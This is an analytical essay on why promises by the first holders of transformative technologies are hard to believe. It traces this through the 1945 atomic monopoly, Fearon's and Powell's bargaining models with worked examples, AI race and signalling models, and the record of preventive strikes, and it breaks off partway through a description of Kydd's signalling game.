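# Trust and commitment problems for the first holders of transformative technologies

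## First possessors and the promises they make

A first possessor is a state or company that holds a powerful technology before others do. The United States was one in the summer of 1945, when no other country had an atomic bomb, and a company whose AI system was far ahead of its competitors' would be another. First possessors tend to promise that they will not use the technology to dominate anyone, or that they will share it, and they often mean it. But the technology also makes them stronger, and a stronger party has less to lose by breaking its word. Others can foresee this, so they may not believe the promises, even though they would like to.

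### The terms, with a bridge

Suppose two firms run ferries across a river, and one of them learns how to build a bridge. The bridge is a transformative technology, meaning one that could change the balance of power or wealth between its holder and everyone else. A slightly faster ferry would not be one. The firm with the bridge is the first possessor, or leader. The other firm is a laggard, behind the leader but still able to compete, since it could delay construction in court or build its own bridge.

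The leader offers to charge low tolls forever if the ferry firm sells its boats and stands aside. Both would prefer this deal to years of litigation. But the ferry firm can see that once the boats are gone, nothing will stop the leader from tripling the toll, so it refuses, and they go to court. In a commitment problem like this one, a deal that both sides prefer fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself now.

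A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because keeping it will still serve the promiser, or because the promiser can't break it or would be worse off for doing so. The low toll would be credible if the leader also owned the shops on the far bank and needed the traffic. Failing that, the leader could look for a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise impossible to break or leaves the promiser worse off for breaking it, such as selling the town half the shares in the bridge. A leader has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is so large that no coalition of others can constrain it. In the town, a firm that owned the bridge, the roads at both ends and the court would have that advantage.

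Small commitment problems arise every day. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who blocks the cars behind while waiting for a parking space. The driver would let them pass if the other drivers could commit to not taking the space. The paper distinguishes soft commitment devices, which penalize breaking a promise, from hard ones, which remove the option of breaking it, as an invading general does by burning his boats so that his army can't retreat. One party can set up some devices alone, but others, such as contracts, need everyone's consent.

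Contracts also need a court to enforce them, and no court has authority over the great powers. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman retells the Norse myth of Fenrir, a wolf whom the gods want to tie up. They promise to free him if he cannot break the fetter, but no higher power can hold them to it, so Fenrir demands to hold the god Tyr's right hand between his jaws as a hostage. The gods keep him bound anyway, and Tyr loses the hand. The hostage gave the gods something to lose by betraying Fenrir, but they thought binding him was worth the loss. Any device that relies on a penalty can fail in the same way when the gain from breaking the promise is large enough.

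### What others fear, and who they are

People who must live with a first possessor can fear that it will use its power against them, as a bridge owner might by refusing passage to opponents. They can also fear that it will stop sharing something they have come to depend on, as if the owner closed the bridge after the last ferry had been scrapped. Easing one fear can worsen the other. If the holder hands over the know-how, others can build for themselves and need not fear being cut off, but then there are more holders to worry about. If it supplies only the finished service, it keeps control of the know-how but makes others more dependent on it.

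Rivals mostly fear that the power will be used against them. They can race to catch up, or they can launch a preventive attack, which is force used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Allies are more likely to fear being cut off. In September 1944 President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short secret note on the atomic bomb. *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944) provided for "full collaboration" between their governments to continue after the defeat of Japan until both decided to end it. Britain's share in the bomb rested on this note, but within seven months Roosevelt was dead and the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask London for a photograph of the page, which Churchill sent in *Prime Minister Churchill to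 the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

The public, at home and abroad, is in a weaker position than either. It cannot race or retaliate. It can use votes, laws and its choices as buyers, but in 1945 it did not know that there was anything to vote on. A promise that reassures one of these audiences may alarm another. For example, the note that offered Britain a lasting partnership also rejected, in its first clause, any move to inform the world with a view to international control.

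### Doubting intentions and doubting future conduct

Others may not believe a holder's promise because they do not know what the holder wants. In 1945 the Soviets had some reason to doubt American intentions. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, argued for pressing ahead alone and using the atomic monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable, according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Stimson, in a paper given to President Truman that July, wanted to explore how the American head start and the Russian wish to take part could help bring about political change inside the Soviet Union. Neither man was planning an attack, but a Soviet official who read their papers would still have concluded that the United States meant to use the bomb as leverage.

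Other Americans saw the lead as a service to everyone. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that continued American leadership in atomic weapons would greatly improve the chances of world peace. He seems to have believed this. The physicist Arthur Compton recalled, in a passage quoted by CERN Courier, asking Groves whether he put the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. Groves answered that mankind came first, then asked Compton to name an agency through which one could do more for mankind than through the United States.

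Even if Stalin could have read Groves's mind and found only goodwill, he would still have had to ask who would control the bombs in ten years, and what that person would do with them when no one could retaliate. The holder's sincerity does not remove this doubt about future conduct. Dafoe and colleagues draw the same distinction in general terms, between cooperation that fails because the parties lack information about each other and cooperation that fails even when they have all the information they could want.

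The Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, illustrates a commitment problem. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Neither player lacks information, so talking does not help. It helps if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, because the other then gains by cooperating too. An unconditional promise to cooperate would not work, because the other player could exploit it by defecting.

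Doubt about a holder's present intentions and doubt about its future conduct call for different evidence, though the two problems are similar and, as Dafoe and colleagues grant, often hard to separate in practice. The holder's letters, spending and past behaviour are all evidence of what it wants now. But it cannot disclose what it or its successors will want after the balance of power has shifted, because there is not yet any fact to disclose. It can only change what a future holder would gain or lose by breaking the promise.

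### The atomic scientists' warnings

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, foresaw most of this before the atomic bomb existed. He escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the British and American project had advanced. He expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. He proposed consulting the Soviet government early, as an ally, about common control of the new weapon. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) includes extracts from the memorandum he wrote in July 1944 to make this case, which warned that a "perpetual menace" might outweigh any temporary advantage.

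*J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Meade, 2023) prints a 1964 talk in which Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, read out more of Bohr's memoranda. Bohr wrote that the powers could be sure of each other's sincerity only once they discussed what concessions each would make. This addressed doubt about intentions. To address doubt about future conduct, he proposed the more drastic remedy of openness, under which every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, would have to be open to international control so that nobody could prepare in secret. In March 1945 he also warned that an offer made late, when preparations for an arms competition were already well advanced, might look like "an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept.

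Roosevelt received Bohr warmly in August 1944, but a few weeks later he and Churchill turned down Bohr's idea at Hyde Park. In the third clause of their note, they ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. Oppenheimer thought that the two leaders had misunderstood Bohr, who wanted a confidential talk with Stalin, not an announcement to the world. But Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr enormously, also said that he knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope" that the talk would have achieved anything.

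In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the University of Chicago made a related case to the Secretary of War. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the American monopoly could not last. Soviet scientists already understood the basic physics, and other nations might need three or four years to overcome the head start and eight to ten to draw level. Every country had reason to dread nuclear war, so the obstacle to an agreement was lack of trust, and how the United States revealed the bomb would decide how much trust there was. A nation that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it on a city would find it very hard to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations.

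The Franck Report argued that no "paper agreement" could suffice, because no nation could stake its existence on another's signature. It outlined two kinds of control. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to separate bomb material on a large scale, though this would also rule out nuclear power. Or the board could allow unlimited production and keep exact accounts of every pound mined, which would require more trust.

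The committee also argued that if agreement was hopeless, the United States should neither use the bomb nor demonstrate it, because silence would delay the race and lengthen the American lead. This part of the report gets less attention, and it creates a problem for the rest. A holder that hoped for an agreement and one that wanted a longer lead would both keep the bomb out of the war, so other governments could not tell from restraint alone which kind they faced. A public demonstration could have helped them tell, at least in part. Franck and colleagues partly saw this problem, since they added that secret development might itself arouse distrust.

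Five days later the Science Panel (1945), four physicists including Oppenheimer who advised the government, recommended telling Russia, France and China about the work before using the weapon, and inviting their suggestions for cooperation. The government's committee on atomic policy agreed. But at the Potsdam conference in July, Truman only remarked casually to Stalin that the United States had a new and quite powerful weapon. The United States made its first full offer of international control, the Baruch Plan, in 1946, after it had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

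### From the bomb to AI

The scientists had described the problem but had no theory of it, and the economist Thomas Schelling supplied much of one. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he was a graduate student reading reviews of a famous book on game theory when he got the idea that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. His best-known illustration, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner promises not to inform on him, and may mean it, but once free he will have no reason to keep quiet. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something he could be blackmailed for, or do such a thing in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he informed.

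James Fearon, a political scientist, applied the idea to war in 1995. War harms both sides, so some settlement should always exist that both prefer to fighting, and Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. Part of his answer was that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand better terms later. The next section works through the model. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the extreme case, an AI project so far ahead that it gains a decisive strategic advantage. Commitment devices would then fail if they relied on other people's power to punish the holder.

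By 2026 writers were treating the promises of AI developers and their governments as a practical question. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) think that AI may soon join the steam engine and electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads into most kinds of work, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Many countries lack the infrastructure to run advanced systems, so they will benefit only if others help them build it or supply the service. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund for AI. The cut-off of foreign access to AI models in June 2026 gave users abroad a concrete reason to ask how long any supplier's promise would last.

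### Who has a claim on the benefits

Gabriel, who works at the AI developer Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, so a promise to share it is closer to meeting an obligation than to being generous. They open with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect the family business. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent free of charge. Estimates of the lives the belt has saved in the United States alone range from 250,000 to 350,000.

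Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make their case with five arguments, and they admit that none of them settles the matter alone. Human rights give people a claim to technology that they need for health, food or education, but the claim ends once those needs are met. Under the principle of beneficence, people should do great good when it requires little sacrifice, and this duty continues after basic needs are met. Critics reply that building advanced AI is expensive, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the expense should be weighed against the gain. They also argue that people's prospects depend largely on where they are born, which nobody chooses, and that access to technology can do much to make those prospects more equal.

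The strand most relevant to AI concerns what Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call the global tree of knowledge. Every invention draws on a stock of ideas built up over millennia, and on the schools, power grids and labour of people alive now. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that nobody owes payment for a public good from which they merely happen to benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers are in a different position because they deliberately take public knowledge on an industrial scale to train their systems. The last strand is the argument that the rules of the world economy are themselves unjust, and that those who profit under them share a duty to put this right.

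The people who paid for the invention and bore the risk have a competing claim. Most attempts at a great invention fail, and investors in the failures get nothing back, so there may be fewer attempts if the successes must be given away. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede much of this. The article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that gives everyone a share in scientific progress also protects the interests of authors, and they accept that inventors may deserve more than others, both for their effort and so that invention continues. But they reject a right to exclusive benefit, because they find it hard to explain how one party's act of inventing could oblige everyone else to keep away from the result. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how large the inventor's share should be, which is what most real disputes are about.

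Even a sound moral claim does little to make a promise credible. The arguments from rights and from birth give the strongest claims to the poorest people, who are also the least able to punish a first possessor that breaks its word. A rival great power can punish it but has a much weaker claim to help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how sharing should work, and they accept that some knowledge is too dangerous to release. In such cases they would share the benefit through tools and services instead. That may well be safer, but it leaves the first possessor free to switch the service off.

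## Why a growing lead makes a promise hard to believe

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes two states that each know how strong the other is, what it wants and what it would lose in a war. Neither is going to change its aims, but they can still end up fighting if one is about to become much stronger. Because their aims are known and fixed, the only doubt is about how they will act in the future.

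### A worked example

Suppose a leader and a laggard have 1 unit of something, such as land, trade or tax revenue, to divide in each of ten periods. If they fight today, each has an even chance of taking all 10 units, and the war costs each side 1. War is therefore worth 4 to each side (half of 10, minus 1). Because fighting wastes 2 units in total, many deals would leave both sides better off. For example, the laggard could take 0.45 in every period and the leader 0.55, for totals of 4.5 and 5.5.

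But suppose the leader has a technology that will be ready in the second period and would let it win 95 per cent of wars. Nine units would then be left. The laggard could expect to win 5 per cent of them, or 0.45, but would lose 1 by fighting. It would do better to accept nothing, and the leader, knowing this, would offer nothing. Under the deal above, the laggard would get 0.45 in the first period and nothing after that.

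The leader could try to transfer something to the laggard in advance, but it has only the first period's unit to give. Peace can therefore give the laggard at most 1, while fighting when the odds are still even gives it 4. So the laggard attacks, and the leader gets 4 instead of 5.5, although it would gladly have signed an agreement that bound it to the deal.

Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough of the oil Americans relied on to drive hard bargains with them. Similarly, a laggard can have reason to fight a leader that will never attack it. If the laggard could commit itself to fighting later, whatever the odds, it would not need to fight now,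 because the leader would gain no leverage from the shift in power. But both sides know that fighting later would be foolish, so the laggard has a commitment problem too.

### How large a shift it takes

The laggard fights when it stands to lose more than the leader can hand over before the shift. In the example, the laggard stands to lose 4, and the leader can hand over 1.

Fearon's own version has no last period. Let p₁ be the leader's chance of winning a war now and p₂ its higher chance from the next period on. Let c be what a war costs the laggard, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a unit next period is worth compared with a unit today. After the shift the leader will take p₂ + c(1 − δ) of each unit, which leaves the laggard just willing to keep the peace. Before the shift, the most generous thing the leader can do is take nothing. If the laggard compares that with fighting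 at once, it attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The left side is roughly the jump in the leader's chance of winning. The right side is the laggard's cost of war multiplied by a number that shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 1. Very patient states would therefore fight over even a small jump, because the single fixed cost of war is small compared with an endless stream of benefits.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, avoids this by assuming that war destroys a fixed fraction, d, of whatever the two sides are dividing. If both sides are patient, war follows when the leader's chance of winning jumps by more than d/(1 − d). When war destroys a fifth of the total, as in the example, the threshold is 25 percentage points, and a jump from 50 to 95 per cent far exceeds it. When war destroys half or more, no jump is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100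 percentage points.

Under Powell's more general condition, war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting, because neither side can credibly promise to accept less than it could secure by force. In the example, the leader's prospects from war rise by 3.55, from 4 to 7.55 in the second period (95 per cent of the nine units then remaining, minus 1), while peace saves only 2. The leader can credibly leave the laggard at most the other 1.45 of those nine units, or 2.45 with the first unit included. This is more than the leader would choose to leave, but still less than 4.

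Powell finds this condition behind coups, long civil wars and laws that one legislature writes so that the next cannot undo them, as well as behind wars between states. In each case, a party that is strong now uses its strength to lock in a share before it weakens, and accepts some losses to do so. A company that expects a competitor to pull ahead could do much the same by suing that competitor, or by lobbying for a law while it still has money and allies.

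### Ways to avoid the war

Slowing the shift in power can be enough to prevent war. Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises by 5 points a period, from 50 per cent in the first period to 95 in the tenth. Between the first and second periods, what the laggard can expect from war falls only from 4 units to 3.05. The leader can make up that loss by giving the laggard 0.95 of the first unit, and it can do the same in later periods with smaller transfers. The laggard ends up with 4 units and the leader with 6, without a war. The leader makes no promise that it will later want to break, because it makes up each small loss as it occurs.

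The prospect of a more destructive war also keeps the peace, but on the leader's terms. If each side would lose 5 units by fighting, war today is worth nothing to the laggard (half of 10, minus 5), so it will accept any offer, even nothing. If the loss were 4, the leader would have to hand over the first unit but could keep the other nine. Very destructive weapons may therefore prevent a war without making anyone's promises more credible.

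The leader could instead give up some of its coming strength. If it could hold its chance of winning at 55 per cent from the second period on, the laggard's later prospects would be worth 3.05. Adding most of the first unit would make peace worth as much to the laggard as fighting. The leader would finish with 6, compared with 4 from a war, so it gains by staying weaker. Fearon thinks this is how to understand the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that had gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Compensation works only if the state can reliably transfer the sources of its power. That is harder with technology than with territory, because a leader can share a technology and still withhold the best of it.

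Concessions can also cause the shift in power they were meant to prevent. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

### Applying the model to AI

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney applies Fearon's argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human performance on nearly all intellectual tasks. Delaney thinks a country that developed ASI alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, and could then break treaties without worrying about losing trade or defence cooperation.

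Delaney adds that other countries need not object to a rival having ASI as such. If the rival could guarantee that it would leave them alone and share the new wealth, they would much prefer this to risking a nuclear war. Since it can't guarantee this, they may attack before it finishes building ASI.

A state that expects a rival to deploy such a system within a year or two can acquiesce, reach an agreement before then, or threaten coercion. Acquiescence is more common than theories of great-power rivalry might imply. Britain gave way to the United States as the leading power without a fight, and the Soviet Union ended in 1991 without a major war. In the worked example, acquiescence is the sensible choice once war would cost more than 4. But it leaves the laggard with whatever the leader chooses to give.

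An agreement would have to cover how the leader tests the system for safety and how it then uses the system. Some uses, such as finding new drugs, would be easy to accept. Research in basic physics would be harder to accept because it might lead to new weapons. Using AI to prevent global catastrophes would also be harder, since it could mean monitoring every other country. The parties could notify each other of large training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, or install locks that let a run start only if both sides consent. A shift in power undermines promises about use after deployment, so these measures would have to start while the laggard could still act against a breach.

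A state could begin with sanctions on chips, finance or cloud computing, then move on to theft or sabotage, which some strategists would turn into a standing deterrent, and finally to military strikes. Sanctions and sabotage tend to delay a determined country without stopping it, so a government that starts with them may have to escalate or give up. An agreement looks like the least bad of these options, but it is the one that depends on solving the commitment problem.

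### Would the lead be decisive?

All of this assumes a large and sudden shift in power. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), ASI would have to improve military capability very fast to give its first developer a decisive military advantage, because rivals could match gradual progress or interfere with it. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear-armed rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions because the case for racing does, but they do not claim that the conditions will be met.

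Fearon himself doubts it in his chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that the research organization RAND commissioned with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people, though Fearon uses the term for anything from current AI to superintelligence. He argues that to escape nuclear retaliation, a country with AGI would need either to destroy all of an opponent's weapons in one strike or to stop nearly every weapon the opponent launched.

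A country attempting a disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse. Even without AGI, the defender could make the strike harder by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks or adding decoys. If a country built a missile shield, its opponents would turn to other ways of delivering a bomb, such as smuggling it in. Fearon points to North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside America's or China's but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He concludes that even explosive economic growth would not let a country with AGI conquer a nuclear-armed one.

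In the worked example, an arsenal that survives the shift would keep the laggard's later share above zero. If the laggard could still secure more than 3 of the 9 later units, peace would be worth more than 4 to it, and it would have no reason to strike. The possibility of a surviving arsenal seems the strongest reason to doubt that the United States and China are in the position of the two states in the example. This reason does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and it applies only weakly to disputes too small to risk a nuclear war over, such as the price of access to AI. Fearon's 2025 chapter is mostly about invasion and coercion over vital interests, whereas his 1995 argument was that a state may fight over the terms of a future peace.

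The lead might also not last. Katzke and Futerman note that if AI spreads through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep up militarily without being first. They could also steal the results, for example by copying a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are most of what a thief would need to run the model. The Manhattan Project could not keep its secrets from the Soviet Union. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also wrote for Kreps and colleagues, expects that AGI will not arrive before the 2030s and will then take more than a few years to work its way into economies and armed forces. He thinks China might be content to let American companies build AGI first if it expects to copy them and make better use of the technology. Miles Brundage, another contributor, forecasts that by 2027 AI will be capable of most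 economically valuable work that people do on computers. If he is right, there will be less time to copy or adapt, though countries would still have to manufacture equipment and train their forces before AI that can do office work changed the military balance.

Mueller's main point is that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects a rival to gain a decisive lead has the same reason to attack as one that rightly expects it. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike on a nuclear arsenal would remain unlikely even if AI improved its chances of success, because no leader could be confident that it would work. But a government that wanted to stop an AI project could attack data centres, power lines or the people who work there, which are much easier targets than a nuclear arsenal.

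### Why states race

A laggard that will neither fight nor give in can try to catch up, and a leader that expects this will hurry too. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind such a race also make it self-defeating. If ASI would give a decisive advantage, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival. The rival might steal the results, which would remove the lead, or attack.

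According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals had not grasped what ASI meant, could not tell how close it was, or thought they were likely enough to win. Rivals who had not grasped what ASI meant would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either. A project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay secret. A race close enough for both sides to think they could win would leave no time to spare for safety. Even the winner might lose control of the system, or the few people who ran it might have enough power to overthrow the winner's government.

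Whether the two sides could stop depends on what each would gain by racing alone. If each would gain, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Katzke and Futerman think ASI is too dangerous for that to be true. In their view no state would build it if it were confident that others would not, so each races only because it expects the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, and it also goes by the name of stag hunt. In their illustration both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their payoff table has to be read with the column player first to match their text.)

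With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is better than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that monitoring need not be perfect. But the result depends heavily on the value of 0 for holding back alone, and they assume that states fear nothing more than being at a rival's mercy. If holding back alone were worth −100, a state would need to be about 93 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. In one of their examples, a government would go ahead because it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of ASI if it does, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI, with results it considers just as bad, if it does not.

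Fearon had a more basic doubt about stag hunts. He thought that if coordination were the only problem, two states could solve it by talking. So if two governments have discussed the danger and are still racing, at least one of them probably thinks it would gain by racing alone, or does not believe what the other says about the danger.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive both games from one model in their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Each of two countries chooses normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c from accidents, misuse or war. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. If the gain is larger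 than c, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration.

Suppose that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a country that does not accelerate wins a quarter of the time against one that does. Accelerating alone then gains 2. If c is 1, both countries race and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back. If c is 3, each will hold back as long as it expects the other to. Once one country races, the other will too, because it faces the danger either way and racing improves its chances of being first.

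Katzke and Futerman therefore disagree with the advocates of racing partly about how much being first is worth and how dangerous it is to hurry. Nobody has good estimates of either. The RAND model assumes that both countries see the gains and dangers the same way, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real governments may not.

Two countries that keep meeting can often cooperate because each can punish the other later. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, countries choose in every round whether to race or develop carefully, until AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime, each country can deter the other by threatening to race forever if the other races even once. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because the game may end before anyone can carry it out. Deterrence also requires each country to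 notice when the other has sped up.

### Whether it helps to know how close a rival is

In a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has some level of ability and gives up part of its speed for safety. The fastest team wins, and a disaster is more likely the less speed the winner gave up. The researchers found that when the teams are hostile enough to one another, knowing everyone's ability makes a disaster more likely. A team that learns it is nearly tied with a rival can win by cutting its safety work slightly, and the rival can do the same.

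In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace this result to the earlier model's extreme assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. They add luck, so that a small lead makes a team only a little more likely to win. Teams that learn they are nearly level still cut corners, but teams that learn they are far apart compete less and spend more on safety. Unless small leads are close to decisive, the second effect is often larger, which makes it safer for everyone to know where they stand. Teams that cannot see one another keep taking risks because they might be level.

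Emery and colleagues also consider disasters caused by the losing teams' systems. This possibility makes races more dangerous. Teams that are behind cut more corners than leaders do, and every team is tempted to rely on the others to be careful.

These models are about accidents, but information can also raise or lower the risk of an attack. Emery and colleagues report a finding by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that, if states choose whether to arm, war is possible only when the arming state knows something about its capabilities that its rival does not. If rivals could see everything, a state that expected them to attack would have no reason to start arming. A model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe implies that an estimate of when a rival will finish a weapon predicts preventive war better than the fact that it is building one.

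Delaney points out that outsiders can estimate the capacity of an AI data centre from satellite images but cannot see what is running inside it. Companies may also keep their best models to themselves for longer as the technology advances. So a rival may know that a project exists and how big it is, but have little idea when it will finish. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection, regards a long period of such uncertainty as the main danger, and suggests that a faster and more open race could be more stable. Brundage, however, thinks speed itself makes governments and companies careless. Openness without speed would seem to address both concerns, but it is hard to arrange among competitors.

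Learning the truth does not always calm people down, either. Powell describes how Britain kept making concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure what he wanted. As it grew more certain, it concluded that he wanted more than it was willing to give. Better information about an AI project could have the same effect if it confirmed the laggard's fears.

### The record of preventive attack

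The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon cites him but makes a narrower claim about 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not have convincingly promised to show restraint toward Austria in the Balkans once it was stronger. But they also hoped Russia would back down over Serbia. Fearon thinks the fear of decline made them more willing to risk war, and that it probably has the same effect in other cases, alongside other causes.

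The United States had the clearest opportunity to strike first between 1945 and 1949, while the Soviet Union was still working on a bomb. Here the first possessor was the one about to lose its advantage, so it had a reason to strike while its monopoly lasted. It did not, probably in large part because a war would have been difficult and destructive. The United States had few bombs at first, the Soviet army stood in the middle of Europe, and Americans had just fought a world war. They also did not know how soon the monopoly would end, and a state that expects to keep its lead for years has less reason to fight now. The Franck committee's estimate of three or four years was about right, but the Soviet test of August 1949 still surprised the American government.

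States have been more willing to attack nuclear programmes when the target had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. The United States and Israel used a computer worm, Stuxnet, to destroy many of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, which slowed its nuclear programme. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions, but the Trump administration later left the agreement and restored sanctions. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran's case involved broken promises as well as fear of a coming shift, so it does not show that the model's mechanism alone leads to war. The contrast with North Korea, which already has the bomb, fits the model's prediction that the harm expected from a war matters a great deal.

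The United States and China would each face a nuclear-armed opponent, so an open war to stop an AI project looks unattractive to both. They would be tempted to try something smaller. Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and missile strikes among the means a state might use against targets such as chip factories, laboratories and electricity supplies. Some of these would cost very little, and the victim might never be sure who was responsible. Katzke and Futerman worry that a government might expect to keep a limited attack from growing into a nuclear war. They cite a war game about a race to very advanced AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A game is weak evidence of what governments would do, since its players don't face the real consequences of their decisions.

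## Restraint as evidence of intentions

A leader with no wish to dominate anyone can try to prove it with a concession, such as disbanding a tank division, halting a line of research or publishing a secret. But a leader that does want to dominate could make the same concession to put its rivals off their guard. The political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded that a concession should change anyone's mind only if a leader bent on domination would be less willing to make it than a restrained one. Such a concession is called a costly signal. A sincere leader may give up very little by making it, because what matters is how much an impostor would lose.

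### What a concession is worth

Suppose a laggard thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the leader is restrained. Restrained leaders make a certain concession 80 per cent of the time, and others make it 20 per cent of the time. Out of 100 leaders, 40 would be restrained, and 32 of those would make the concession, as would 12 of the other 60. So 32 of the 44 leaders who make the concession are restrained, and a laggard that sees the concession should raise its belief from 40 to about 73 per cent.

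The laggard must then decide whether to hold back or race. Suppose it gets 0 if both sides hold back, −10 if it holds back and the leader exploits it, and −4 if it races. If the laggard thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the leader will also hold back, holding back is worth −6 on average, so it races. At 73 per cent, holding back is worth about −2.7, so it holds back. The threshold is 60 per cent, where a 40 per cent chance of losing 10 equals the loss of 4 from racing.

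When a leader makes no concession, the laggard's belief that it is restrained falls to 14 per cent, because only 8 of the 56 leaders that make none are restrained. If both kinds of leader were equally likely to make the concession, the belief would stay at 40 per cent however large the concession was. If the laggard's belief started at 20 per cent, a concession would raise it only to 50, and the laggard would keep racing. A second concession of the same kind would raise the belief to 80, provided that an impostor that had made the first was still unlikely to make the second, but a patient impostor might well make both.

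### Large enough to mean something, small enough to risk

Offensive realists, scholars who think that states must assume the worst of one another, doubt that concessions can usefully reveal a state's intentions. They argue that if restraint would leave a well-meaning state exposed, it will be too frightened to take the risk. If restraint is safe, hostile states will fake it while they wait for a better moment to act.

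Kydd replied that two wary states can start with something of moderate importance. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) presents his model as a two-round game. The players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, see each other's choice, and then choose again. In the second round, both get 0 if both defect, and a player who cooperates with a defector loses 1. Benign players get 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from defecting against a cooperator, while hostile players get 1 and 2 respectively. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, which measures that round's stakes.

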